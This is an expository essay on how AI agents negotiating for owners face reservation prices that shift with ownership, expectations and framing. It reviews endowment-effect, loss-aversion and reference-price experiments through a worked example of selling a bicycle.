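# Delegated AI negotiators when principals' valuations depend on ownership and framing

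## What a negotiating agent needs to know, and why an owner cannot simply supply it

In delegated negotiation, one party, the agent, bargains on behalf of another, the principal. Estate agents and lawyers have long done this for a fee, and AI systems that run on large language models can now do it too. A person tells the system what to buy or sell, and the system exchanges messages and offers with the other side until they agree or give up.

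Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI negotiators to spread first where people already hire intermediaries, as in property sales and job search. They point out that an agent has to know what its principal wants, but the principal may be unable to state her preferences fully or consistently, or the agent may misread what she states. Better models reduce misreading, but they may not make the principal any more able to state her preferences.

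An agent selling a house needs to know how the owner trades a high price against a quick sale, and the lowest price she would accept. That trade-off is simpler to learn than a buyer's tastes in light, rooms and nearby parks, so selling is sometimes treated as the easy case. The lowest price is harder to establish. Experiments in economics have found that the least people will accept for something they own is often more than double the most they would pay for the same thing. Economists call this the endowment effect, and because of it even an honest owner can give the agent two different candidates for her lowest price.

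### How a price negotiation works

Suppose two people haggle over a single item. The seller's reservation price, s, is the lowest price she would accept, and the buyer's, b, is the highest he would pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard set-up, in which a sale at price p gives the seller a gain of p − s and the buyer a gain of b − p, and both get zero if they fail to agree. When b is at least as high as s, any price from s to b leaves both sides no worse off than walking away. Negotiators call this interval the zone of possible agreement, and its width, b − s, is the gain from trade, or surplus. When b is below s, no price suits both, and the right result is no sale. Each side knows only its own reservation price, so neither can tell at the outset whether a mutually acceptable price exists.

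A reservation price depends on the alternative to a deal. A seller who can get $60 from a shop down the road should not take $55 from a neighbour, whatever she thinks of the item. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty among bargaining language models, each model's instructions state its reservation price and that it can always trade with the market at that price if bargaining fails. If a seller has no outside offer, her alternative is to keep the item, and her reservation price is what keeping it is worth to her.

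None of this determines how the two sides divide the surplus. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution predicts an equal split when both sides stand to lose equally from a breakdown. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the sides take turns making offers while delay reduces the gains, and the more patient side does better. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when reservation prices are private, no voluntary scheme that rewards honest reports and needs no outside subsidy can, in general, bring about every worthwhile trade.

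People can come close to splitting the gains equally when the values are clear. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had 35 pairs of Canadian students bargain over a ticket that its owner could cash in for $3 and the partner for $5. Twenty-nine pairs traded, at an average price of $4.09, and twelve settled on exactly $4.00, an equal split.

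Researchers who test language models as negotiators give each model its reservation price, just as these students were given the value of their tickets. Bergemann and colleagues make this limit absolute by assigning a utility of minus infinity to any price beyond it. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent is "assigned only a reservation value" and scored on the share of the surplus it wins. In those tests, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each closed about 99 percent of the possible deals, but Claude Opus 4.6 took 69 percent of the available surplus and GPT-5.5 took 61 percent.

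These differences matter when choosing an agent, but they measure only how well a model bargains within a given limit. The scores can't show whether that limit reflects what the principal would accept. A model that keeps perfectly to its minimum price will turn down sales its principal would have welcomed if the minimum is too high, and if it is too low, the model will make sales she would have refused, which the benchmark will count as gains.

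### Selling prices, buying prices and frames

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest price at which an owner would give up a good. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price a non-owner would pay to get it. Under standard economic theory, one person's WTA and WTP should be almost equal for small purchases. Owning a mug, for example, adds so little to a person's wealth that it should raise her price only slightly, if at all.

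The theory also predicts that her price will stay the same when the frame changes. A frame is a way of presenting a choice, such as selling or buying, that doesn't change the possible outcomes. For example, one person receives a mug and is asked whether she would sell it for $5. Another person, who has no mug, is offered a choice between a mug and $5. Each goes home with either a mug or $5, so the two questions differ only in frame.

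A gap between selling and buying prices would mean little if it came from haggling. Sellers often profit by naming a high price and buyers by naming a low one, and people may carry this habit into an experiment. Experimenters therefore use incentive-compatible procedures, which give people a reason to state their true price. The best known is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964.

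An owner writes down the lowest price she would accept for her mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the draw is at least as high as her figure, she sells at the drawn price; otherwise she keeps the mug. Suppose the mug is worth $5 to her. If she writes $7 and the draw is $6, she keeps a mug worth $5 and misses $6 in cash. If she writes $3 and the draw is $4, she sells a mug worth $5 for $4. Writing $5 avoids both mistakes, and no other figure can do better, because her figure determines only whether she sells, not the price.

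A choice list serves the same purpose with simpler questions. It has a row for each possible price, and on every row the owner ticks "sell" or "keep". One row is then picked at random, and her choice on that row is carried out. Since any row might be picked, she has no reason to misstate her preference on any of them. The row where she switches from "keep" to "sell" shows the lowest price she would accept, to within one step of the list.

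Both procedures get people to answer the experimenter's question honestly, but the same person might give a different figure under another framing.

### The mug markets

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested this with 44 students at Cornell. They first ran three markets in tokens. Each student was told privately how much cash the experimenter would redeem a token for, and filled in a choice list as a buyer or a seller. The experimenters then announced the price at which supply met demand and the number of trades. Next, they gave every other student a Cornell coffee mug, which sold for $6 at the bookstore, and ran four markets in mugs under the same rules. They picked one of these four at random afterwards and carried out only its trades.

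Mugs were handed out at random, so owners and non-owners should have included equal numbers of people who liked mugs. If owning a mug does not change its value, about half of the 22 mugs start with people who value them less than some non-owner does, and about 11 should change hands. The prediction held for tokens, with 12, 11 and 10 trades in three markets where 11 were expected each time. For mugs, only a fifth of the expected trades took place, and the median selling price was more than twice the median buying price. Four rounds of practice did not close the gap between buyers and sellers.

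The tokens make the result persuasive. If confusion about the forms, the effort of trading or a habit of haggling had caused it, trade in tokens would have been held back too, and it was not. However, nobody wants a token for its own sake. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, so a bicycle dealer could probably give an agent a single value for a bicycle without trouble.

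Students might still have misstated their values in the hope of moving the market price. A further experiment removed that incentive by setting the price at random, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and told students that answering truthfully was in their interest, but the gap remained. Two more experiments added a third group, the choosers, who owned no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price. The median valuations and the trades were as follows.

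| Mug experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | Trades (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random price, 59 students | $5.75 | no such group | $2.25 | 6 (14.5) |
| Three groups, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 (12.5) |
| Three groups, price tags left on, 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 (19) |

Sellers and choosers faced identical outcomes, a mug or a sum of money, but the sellers' median valuation was at least double the choosers'. Differences in wealth cannot explain this. Choosers' valuations were also much closer to buyers' than to sellers', so most of the gap between buyers and sellers seems to come from reluctance to give up the mug, and less of it from reluctance to spend money.

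The gap also reduces trade in face-to-face bargaining, which is closer to an agent's work than a classroom market is. The 35 pairs who had readily traded tickets then bargained over a 400-gram chocolate bar that one member of each pair owned. Only seven bars were sold, compared with an expected 17.5, even though the would-be buyers had cash from the ticket sales.

### How large the gap is

Later work has looked beyond students and mugs. In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) used a long-running German household survey whose respondents were randomly given either a towel or a notebook and could swap it for the other at the end of the interview. Thirty-two percent swapped, compared with the roughly half expected if the random assignment had not affected what people wanted.

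The usual measure of the monetary gap is the ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP). *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999), the working-paper version of a meta-analysis published in 2002, covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The mean ratio was 7.17 and the median 2.60. A few huge values raise the mean, even after the removal of the most extreme, a ratio of 2,858 from a study of food contaminated with salmonella. The ratio depended most on the kind of good, averaging 10.41 for public and non-market goods such as clean air, 2.92 for ordinary private goods and 2.10 for lotteries.

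With more than a decade of further studies to draw on, *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) also finds a smaller gap for ordinary private goods and likewise concludes that hypothetical questions and weak methods cannot account for all of the disparity. *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020) reports Tunçel and Hammitt's overall ratio of WTA to WTP as 3.28 and finds a lower ratio for health care, roughly 1.6 to 1.9.

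The two general reviews found opposite results for incentive-compatible procedures, which were associated with higher ratios in Horowitz and McConnell's data and lower ratios in Tunçel and Hammitt's. The later review also found smaller gaps among people with experience of valuing the good, in real markets or over repeated trials. A ratio between two and three is a reasonable first guess for a household object whose owner seldom sells such things, but the ratio for any one person could be far from it.

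*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) gives a strong reason to doubt that an agent can work out an owner's buying price by dividing her selling price by some standard factor. In the study, 4,000 American adults both bought and sold lottery tickets. WTA exceeded WTP as usual, but across people the two were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated, and the paper shows that noise in the answers does not explain this. Two earlier studies that Horowitz and McConnell cite found modest positive correlations, of 0.35 and 0.24. The link may be tighter for familiar objects such as bicycles, but even a correlation of 0.35 would leave most of the variation in one price unexplained by the other.

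### Which number for Maya's bicycle?

Maya owns a bicycle and wants an AI agent to sell it. She would not sell it for less than $90, yet if she had no bicycle, she would pay at most $40 for an identical one. Her ratio of 2.25 is not unusual in the mug experiments. Both figures are honest, and she would give the same ones on a choice list with real money at stake. The prices from $40 to $90 form her frame-dependent range. At $70, for example, she would keep the bicycle if asked to sell it, but keep her money if asked to buy one.

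Maya's agent meets a buyer who will pay up to $70. If her floor is set at $90, there is no zone of possible agreement, and a well-behaved agent walks away. If it is set at $40, an equal split of the $30 surplus gives a price of $55, and the agent reports a success even though Maya would have turned that price down. The choice of floor matters even when both floors allow a sale. With a buyer who will pay up to $120, an equal split gives $105 from a floor of $90 but $80 from a floor of $40, which is again less than Maya would accept.

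An outside offer does not settle which floor the agent should use. If a shop will pay $60, an agent with a floor of $40 should raise it to $60, but an agent with a floor of $90 should ignore the shop, because Maya would rather keep the bicycle than sell it there. The floors reflect different values for keeping the bicycle, which a market price does not measure. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in their review *The Endowment Effect*, note the same difficulty in public policy, where it is unclear whether officials should rely on people's selling or buying prices for a non-market good when the two differ.

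The agent could question Maya and take her answer as the limit. This respects her authority over her own property, but every question has a frame, which can affect her answer. If the agent asks "What is the least you would take?", she should say $90. The question "Which would you rather have, the bicycle or $60?" offers the same two outcomes as a sale at that price, but if Maya resembles the choosers in the mug experiments, her answers to a series of such questions will imply a figure well below $90.

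The agent could estimate the owner's value from her past choices, such as what she paid for her last bicycle or which offers she has turned down. These choices are real, but they depend on whether she was buying or selling. Purchases give information about what she will pay, and refused offers about what she will accept. The results of Chapman and colleagues suggest that an agent cannot reliably infer one from the other.

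The agent could instead correct Maya's stated floor, on the ground that part of her $90 is a mistake. To do that, it needs an explanation for the extra $50. A dislike of losses could produce both of her prices from a single underlying value, but so could several rival mechanisms. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler held that many such gaps reflect a real effect of a person's starting position on what she prefers, rather than a mistake. If they are right about Maya, an agent that sells her bicycle for $55 has overridden a real preference. But an agent that refuses $70 has lost her a sale she wanted if her $90 is a bargaining habit that she never meant to apply to her own agent.

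## How a reference point changes the prices a person will accept

Maya's selling price of $90 and her buying price of $40 can both come from one underlying value if she counts outcomes as gains and losses and gives the losses more weight. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this idea in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles, and Richard Thaler applied it to ownership a year later. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) developed the idea into a model that gives exact prices. Many later experiments have tested the model, and some have contradicted it.

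### One value behind two prices

The reference point is the state of affairs against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. In the model, her satisfaction with an outcome is its ordinary value to her plus a term for the gains and losses. Three symbols describe it:

- v is the consumption value of the bicycle in dollars, meaning what having it is worth to Maya apart from any feeling of gain or loss.
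- η (eta) is the weight she gives to gains and losses compared with consumption value. If η is zero, she behaves as standard theory predicts.
- λ (lambda) is the weight of a loss compared with a gain of the same size. A λ above 1 means loss aversion, and a λ below 1 means that gains count for more, which economists call gain-seeking.

A gain worth x dollars therefore adds ηx to her satisfaction, and a loss worth x subtracts ηλx. She judges the bicycle and the money separately. If she judged them together, trading a bicycle she values at $60 for $60 in cash would involve no loss, and the model would produce no endowment effect.

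Suppose her reference point is the status quo, in which she owns the bicycle. Keeping it gives her v, with no gain or loss. Selling it at price p gives her p in money, a gain of ηp and a loss of ηλv. She sells if p + ηp − ηλv is at least v, so her lowest selling price is

WTA = v(1 + ηλ) / (1 + η).

If she owns no bicycle, buying one gives her v and a gain of ηv, but costs her p and a loss of ηλp. She buys if v + ηv − p − ηλp is at least zero, so her highest buying price is

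WTP = v(1 + η) / (1 + ηλ).

With v = 60, η = 1 and λ = 2, the first formula gives a selling price of 60 × 3/2 = $90 and the second gives a buying price of 60 × 2/3 = $40. Loss aversion multiplies her value by 1.5 when she sells and divides it by 1.5 when she buys. We can call this factor, (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η), her loss multiple. Other combinations, such as η = 0.5 with λ = 2.5, give the same multiple, so her prices alone are not enough to determine η and λ separately.

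The model also covers the choosers in the mug experiments. A chooser in Maya's position has neither the bicycle nor the money, so she counts either one as a gain. The weights cancel, and her price is v, or $60.

### If spending money does not feel like a loss

Suppose Maya hates to part with her bicycle but weighs a dollar spent the same as a dollar gained. Buying then gives her v + ηv − p − ηp, so she will pay up to v. Her buying price rises from $40 to $60, while her selling price stays at $90. As Ericson and Fuster note, loss aversion for the good is enough by itself to produce an endowment effect.

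The mug experiments provide a rough test of whether people mind losing money as much as losing a mug. If they do, the sellers' price divided by the choosers' should equal the choosers' price divided by the buyers'. In the experiment with 77 students, the ratios of median prices were 2.3 and 1.1, which suggests that paying hardly felt like a loss. In the experiment with 117 students, who saw the price tags, the ratios were much closer to equal, at 2.0 and 1.75.

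This uncertainty makes it hard to infer Maya's consumption value from her prices. If she minds both kinds of loss equally, v is $60, the square root of 90 × 40. If spending does not feel like a loss, her buying price of $40 is v itself, and her loss multiple is 2.25. So an agent that knew both prices exactly still could not tell whether $50 was more or less than the bicycle's consumption value.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people measure gains and losses from what they expected to have, whether or not they own it yet. This assumption offers a reason for two cases, noted by Tversky and Kahneman in 1991, in which giving something up does not feel like a loss. A shopper who expected to pay a certain price for shoes counts only what she pays above that price as a loss. A merchant who expects to sell his stock does not feel each sale as a loss.

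### When expectations set the reference point

If Maya expects to keep the bicycle, her reference point is the same as the status quo, and she refuses anything under $90. Suppose instead that she has come to expect a sale at price p. Selling now gives her just p, since it is what she expected. Keeping the bicycle gives her v and an unexpected gain of ηv, but she loses money she was counting on, which costs her ηλp. She sells if p is at least v + ηv − ηλp, which works out as

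p ≥ v(1 + η) / (1 + ηλ).

The right-hand side is the same as her buying price, so she now accepts anything from $40.

Maya is offered $70 for the bicycle, for example. If she expects to keep it, keeping it is worth 60 to her and selling is worth 70 + 70 − 120 = 20, so she keeps it. If she expects to sell, selling is worth 70 and keeping the bicycle is worth 60 + 60 − 140 = −20, so she sells. In both cases she does what she expected to do. Kőszegi and Rabin use the term "personal equilibrium" for a plan that a person will want to carry out once she expects to. Maya has two personal equilibria at prices between $40 and $90, her frame-dependent range, so her consumption value does not determine what she will do at those prices.

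Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a person who can choose among such plans will pick the one that makes her best off, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. At $70, that is the plan to sell, which is worth 70 to her, while the plan to keep the bicycle is worth 60. Under this rule, if she faces a single known price, she sells above $60 and keeps the bicycle below it, so the endowment effect disappears. Expectations can explain the effect only if owners come to expect to keep their things even at prices where planning to sell would make them better off.

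An agent's progress reports could therefore change the limit it is supposed to respect. Suppose it tells Maya that the bicycle is as good as sold for $80, and the buyer then offers only $45. Accepting is worth 45 − 2 × 35 = −25 to her, because she feels the missing $35 as a loss. Refusing is worth 60 + 60 − 2 × 80 = −40. She therefore accepts $45, half the minimum she would have accepted the day before. She is worse off than if the agent had said nothing and she had kept the bicycle, which would have been worth 60 to her.

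Car dealers use a similar method on buyers. They promise a very low price, let the customer get used to the idea of owning the car, and then raise the price. In Kőszegi and Rabin's account, expecting to own the car increases the amount a customer will pay, but comparing the new price with the promised one reduces it, so the method can fail if the increase is too large. With Maya's weights, someone who values a bicycle at $60 would pay up to $40 if she had not expected to buy one, but up to $70 if she had been firmly promised one for $30.

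In the model, the reference point comes from what a person believed between first thinking about the decision and shortly before the outcome. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it is not coming will still feel a loss. A remark from the agent just before Maya decides should therefore influence her less than a week of believing that the bicycle was gone.

### What happened when experimenters forced exchanges

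In an ordinary mug experiment, owners probably expect to keep their mugs, so ownership and expectation lead to the same prediction. Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014), in *Randomizing Endowments*, separated the two by telling people the probability that they would have to trade at the market price, whatever they had written on their forms. A seller who faced a 50 percent chance of a forced trade could not expect to keep her mug, even if she refused every price.

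Call the chance of a forced exchange q. Selling now feels like losing the mug only to the extent that the seller expected to keep it, so that loss has a weight of 1 − q. Keeping the mug means giving up money she partly expected, and that loss has a weight of q. Her lowest selling price becomes

v × (1 + ηλ − qη(λ − 1)) / (1 + η + qη(λ − 1)).

The buyer's highest price is v multiplied by the reciprocal of the same fraction. As q rises, the seller's price falls and the buyer's rises. When q is 50 percent, the two prices are equal, because the seller and the buyer both expect an even chance of ending up with the mug or the money. Above 50 percent, buyers should value the mug more than sellers do.

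Goette and colleagues tested this on 930 people in Switzerland. Half of them were in the main experiment, which took place in a first-year economics class. Sellers had a university mug and buyers had 10 Swiss francs, then worth about $10. In a second experiment, law students read about the forced exchange before they saw the mug, in case the economics students had formed their expectations before learning the rule. A third experiment kept that order but drew the price at random. The table gives the mean selling price, then the mean buying price. Its second column gives the model's predictions for someone with Maya's values.

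| Chance of forced exchange | Model, for Maya's values | Economics class (francs) | Rule explained first (francs) | Random price (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $90 / $40 | 6.96 / 4.45 | not run | not run |
| 25% | $73 / $49 | 7.06 / 3.65 | 5.99 / 3.24 | 5.21 / 2.98 |
| 50% | $60 / $60 | 6.40 / 3.73 | 6.03 / 3.97 | 4.88 / 3.19 |
| 75% | $49 / $73 | 7.07 / 4.08 | 5.41 / 4.64 | 5.66 / 2.91 |
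| 99% | $40 / $89 | not run | not run | 6.21 / 4.09 |

In the economics class, the gap at 50 percent was 2.67 francs, slightly more than the 2.51 francs without forced exchange. Sellers still asked more than buyers offered at 75 percent, and even people who were almost certain to lose their mugs asked about two francs more than buyers would pay. The law students' results fit the model best. Their buying price rose by 1.40 francs between the 25 and 75 percent conditions, about half the increase the model predicts. At 75 percent, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but it never reversed.

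Goette and colleagues concluded in 2014 that their results uniformly rejected the model's predictions. *Randomizing Endowments* (Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019), the published version of the same experiments, reports tentative support for the idea that the chance of a forced exchange affects attitudes to trading, but warns that small changes in design alter the results. The law students' buying prices give some support to this milder conclusion, but the prices set by sellers, whose position is closer to Maya's, give very little.

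The 2014 paper offers projection bias as one possible explanation. This is the tendency to assume that we will feel in the future much as we do now. A seller holding a mug may not imagine how she would feel after getting used to the idea of losing it. If so, announcing a probability is a weak way to change expectations. Living with an expected sale for several days might do more, but the experiments do not test that.

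Earlier studies had varied the chance that people who wanted to exchange their objects could do so. Goette and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Ericson and Fuster found in 2011 that people kept their objects more often when an exchange was unlikely to go through, but Ori Heffetz and John List found no significant effect in a much larger sample in 2014. Neither result is strong evidence either way, because an owner who already expects to keep her object has no reason to change her mind when trading becomes less likely.

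### Whether differences between people explain the failure

The usual tests assume that everyone is loss-averse. When a forced exchange is likely, loss-averse people should become more willing to trade and gain-seeking people less willing, so an average over both types could hide two real effects. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, a draft whose exchange experiment is now part of a larger paper, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026).

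In the experiment, each of 1,024 participants in Bonn received one of two objects, such as a picnic mat or a thermos, and said which they liked more, wanted more and would rather keep. The researchers gave a higher estimate of λ to people who favoured their own object more than the average person did. Participants then received one of two new objects and could exchange it for the other. Some chose freely, and others faced a 50 percent chance of a forced exchange.

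The threat of a forced exchange made no difference on average, with 38 percent choosing to trade in each condition, but its effect depended on λ. On the paper's fitted line, the threat made someone with a λ of 2 about 10 percentage points more likely to trade and someone with a λ of 1 about 12 points less likely. The estimates of λ came from one pair of objects and predicted choices about another, so a liking for thermoses cannot explain the pattern.

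This is good evidence that expectations matter to some people, but weaker evidence for the model as a whole. Under the model, someone with a λ of 1 should not react to the forced exchange, yet the fitted effect is negative for λ below about 1.5. The estimates of λ also accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in who traded, so they would be little help in predicting one person's decision. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that ownership itself, attention and other influences probably affect behaviour alongside expectations.

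Differences in λ also don't easily explain the mug prices. At a 50 percent chance of forced exchange, the formula gives a price of v for both sellers and buyers, regardless of how loss-averse they are. If roughly three quarters of people are loss-averse, as Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimate for their participants, most of the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices should have disappeared, but none of it did in the economics class.

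The evidence fits a mix of ownership and expectation better than either alone. Ericson and Fuster argue that a person may have several reference points at once, such as what she owns and what she expects. The forced-exchange formula can also describe this mix if q now stands for expectation's share of the weight. If Maya expects a sale and gives ownership and expectation equal weight, her lowest price falls from $90 to $60. If ownership carries four fifths of the weight, it falls only to about $76. The Swiss sellers barely changed their prices, which suggests that $76 is the closer estimate for an owner and that an agent's optimistic report would lower Maya's price by less than the full $50. Even a $14 drop would lead her to accept an $80 offer she would otherwise refuse.

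### How large loss aversion is

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles. They estimated a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary far more. In the 2021 working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the middle half ranged from 1.34 to 2.38. There they also mention a smaller analysis in which other researchers used the raw data from 17 articles on gambles and found an average of only 1.31.

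Maya's λ of 2 is close to the mean of 1.955, but the two numbers measure different things. Most of the studies use Kahneman and Tversky's definition, which compares the total impact of a loss with that of a gain. The equivalent in Kőszegi and Rabin's model is the loss multiple, which is only 1.5 for Maya. If her loss multiple were 1.955, she would sell a bicycle worth $60 to her for no less than $117 and buy it for no more than $31, a ratio of 3.8. If her λ were 1.955, with η still at 1, the prices would be $89 and $41, a ratio of 2.2. Tunçel and Hammitt found an overall WTA/WTP ratio of 3.28, which lies between these two. Brown and colleagues excluded studies of the gap between WTA and WTP from their analysis, so the rough agreement does not come from counting the same data twice.

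An average is a poor guide to any one owner. Campos-Mercade and colleagues classed 24 percent of the participants in their exchange experiment as gain-seeking, and they cite estimates as high as 59 percent for the general population. If Maya had a λ of 0.5, she would sell her bicycle for as little as $45 and pay up to $80 for another, reversing the usual order of the two prices.

This variation may also help explain why Chapman and colleagues found almost no positive correlation between people's selling and buying prices. A person who values a good more will name a higher price in both roles, but a person who is more loss-averse will ask more as a seller and offer less as a buyer. If people differ enough in both respects, the two effects on the correlation can cancel out.

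An agent might try to measure Maya's λ with a few quick, easily scored questions about gambles, but her answers may tell it very little about how she feels about her bicycle. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between loss aversion in different settings. But in a second experiment by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, with 500 people in San Diego, estimates of λ from gambles had a correlation of only 0.09 with estimates from the same people's decisions about how much to work for pay. The gamble estimates also did not predict how those people responded to a change in expected earnings.

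## Why owners ask more than buyers pay

Loss aversion is the best-known explanation for the gap between Maya's selling price of $90 and her buying price of $40, but economists and psychologists have proposed others. She may like the bicycle more because it is hers. She may refuse to sell for much less than such bicycles usually cost. She may have misunderstood the question and given an opening offer instead of her limit. Or being asked to sell may make her think of reasons to keep the bicycle before reasons to part with it.

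An agent could use the right explanation to predict what could change her price. Learning what used bicycles cost might lower her $90 price if she is trying to avoid a bad deal, but it would not change the price if she set it out of fondness for the bicycle.

### Loss aversion

If Maya is loss-averse, she asks for more than the bicycle's consumption value because she wants compensation for the feeling of losing it. In a well-known demonstration from 1989, Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later let them swap. Ericson and Fuster report that 90 percent of the people who started with chocolate kept it, but only 11 percent of those who started with a mug chose chocolate. In a third group, who started with neither, 44 percent chose chocolate. Nobody had to name a price, so a habit of haggling cannot explain the difference.

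Workers also seem to respond more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain. Ericson and Fuster describe a 2012 experiment in which Hossain and List promised factory workers a bonus for reaching a target, but told some of them that the bonus was provisionally theirs and that they would lose it if they fell short. Those workers produced more, although the bonus was the same size. In another 2012 study, Fryer and colleagues paid teachers in advance and took the money back if their students missed a target. Maths scores rose by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, while an ordinary bonus had no effect. These results make loss aversion more believable in general, but neither study tested people selling their possessions.

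Loss aversion may not explain Knetsch's result, because the people who would lose the mug also owned it, and owning it could have made them like it more. One way to separate these explanations is to offer owners a swap for something very similar, which involves hardly any loss. Gretchen Chapman tried this in four experiments in 1998. Ericson and Fuster cite her work as evidence that the endowment effect shrinks for similar items, but Shu's *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* reports that only one of the four experiments showed this.

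If loss aversion explains Maya's $90 price, an agent would find that facts about the market have little direct effect on it. Her price would fall if she came to expect a sale, but the experiments with forced exchanges suggest it might not fall far.

### Liking a thing because it is yours

People tend to think well of themselves, and some psychologists argue that this good opinion extends to their belongings. On this account, called mere ownership, Maya values her bicycle more than an identical one in a shop, even if nobody has asked her to sell it.

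Testing the idea requires buyers who already own a mug. In *Bad riddance or good rubbish?*, Morewedge, Shu and colleagues (2009) gave people a mug and asked what they would pay for a second, identical one. These buyers weren't giving up a mug, so loss aversion gives them no reason to pay more than other buyers. If anything, they should pay less, because a second mug is usually less useful than the first. Yet they were willing to pay as much as sellers demanded.

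According to Shu's draft on the experiment, which had 90 student participants, sellers asked $4.26 for their mug on average, and buyers without a mug offered $2.47. Buyers who already had one offered $4.52 for another. Both groups of owners also rated the mug higher than non-owners did on a combined score for qualities such as style and usefulness.

To check whether mugs are worth more in pairs, the researchers asked a fourth group to price two mugs together. This group offered an average of $4.44 for the pair, or $2.22 per mug. Other buyers offered $2.47 for one mug, so a second mug was worth about $1.97 to someone who started with none. The owners offered more than twice that for a second mug.

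This is strong evidence against loss aversion as the whole explanation, but the owners may have had other reasons to like the mug. Ericson and Fuster suggest they may have seen it as a gift, or taken the experimenter's choice as a sign of quality. A 1998 study by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein found no extra liking after a few minutes of ownership and only some after about an hour. Simmons (2015) also points out in *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect* that the gap appears even when people only imagine owning something, which should give them little time to grow fond of it.

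Legal ownership may matter less than feeling like the owner. Reb and Connolly note in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* (2007) that someone who borrows a bicycle may resent having to return it. But a newly bought computer may not feel like the buyer's own until she has used it for a while. Their experiments suggested that physical possession explained the gap in prices better than legal ownership did. In a 2009 experiment by Knetsch and Wong, people holding an item were very reluctant to swap it even though the experimenters had told them it was not yet theirs.

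If this account is right about Maya, the bicycle is worth $90 to her while she has it and would be worth $40 if she didn't, so the $40 understates what she would lose by giving it up. An agent might also expect her to ask less for a bicycle that has spent two years in a relative's garage than for one she rides to work.

### Avoiding a bad deal

People also judge a price by comparing it with the usual one. In a 1985 study by Richard Thaler, people imagined sitting on a beach while a friend offered to fetch them a bottle of their favourite beer. On average, they authorised the friend to spend $2.65 if the beer came from a fancy hotel but only $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery store, although they would drink the same beer on the same beach either way. The friend, like Maya's agent, had a price limit that depended on what the principal expected the beer to cost.

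*A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect* (Weaver and Frederick, 2012) explains the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices by people's reluctance to accept a bad deal. In their model, a person has a consumption value, v, and a reference price, r, usually the market price. If r is above v, selling at v feels like a bad deal, so a seller asks for more than v, while a buyer still offers v. If r is below v, paying v feels like a bad deal, so a buyer offers less than v, while a seller still asks for v. The two prices are equal only when r equals v.

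In the simplest version of their model, the price that moves is a weighted average,

price = αr + (1 − α)v,

where α (alpha) is the weight on the reference price, from 0 to 1. Suppose Maya's consumption value is $40 and she believes that bicycles like hers sell for $140. If α is one half, she asks for (140 + 40) / 2 = $90 as a seller and offers $40 as a buyer. These are the same two prices that loss aversion produced from a consumption value of $60. But if she now finds out that such bicycles sell for only $60, her selling price falls to $50 and her buying price stays at $40.

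According to Weaver and Frederick, sellers cause most of the gap in practice because most people would not buy most products at the shop price. This means r is well above v for a typical object.

The researchers tested the model by changing the reference price. In one experiment, 125 people each chose their favourite from four kinds of candy, and some received a box of it. The researchers truthfully told some participants that a local cinema charged $4.00 for a box and the others that a Target store charged $1.49. In a second experiment, they put different price stickers on mechanical pencils. A third used a lottery ticket with a one-in-three chance of paying $2.50, and the instructions emphasised either the most likely payout, which was nothing, the average payout of 83 cents, or the top prize. All three experiments used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

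| Good | Suggested reference price | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Candy | $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Pencil | $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 |
| Pencil | $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 |
| Lottery ticket | $2.50 | $1.45 | $0.84 |
| Lottery ticket | $0.83 | $0.87 | $0.82 |
| Lottery ticket | $0 | $0.91 | $0.44 |

For candy and pencils, the lower reference price cut what sellers asked by almost half and had no clear effect on buyers. At the higher reference price, the sellers' price was slightly more than halfway from the buyers' price to the reference price, so one half is a reasonable weight for Maya. The lottery ticket results are the hardest to explain by loss aversion. The gap between sellers' and buyers' prices almost vanished at the middle reference price and returned at the lowest one because buyers offered less.

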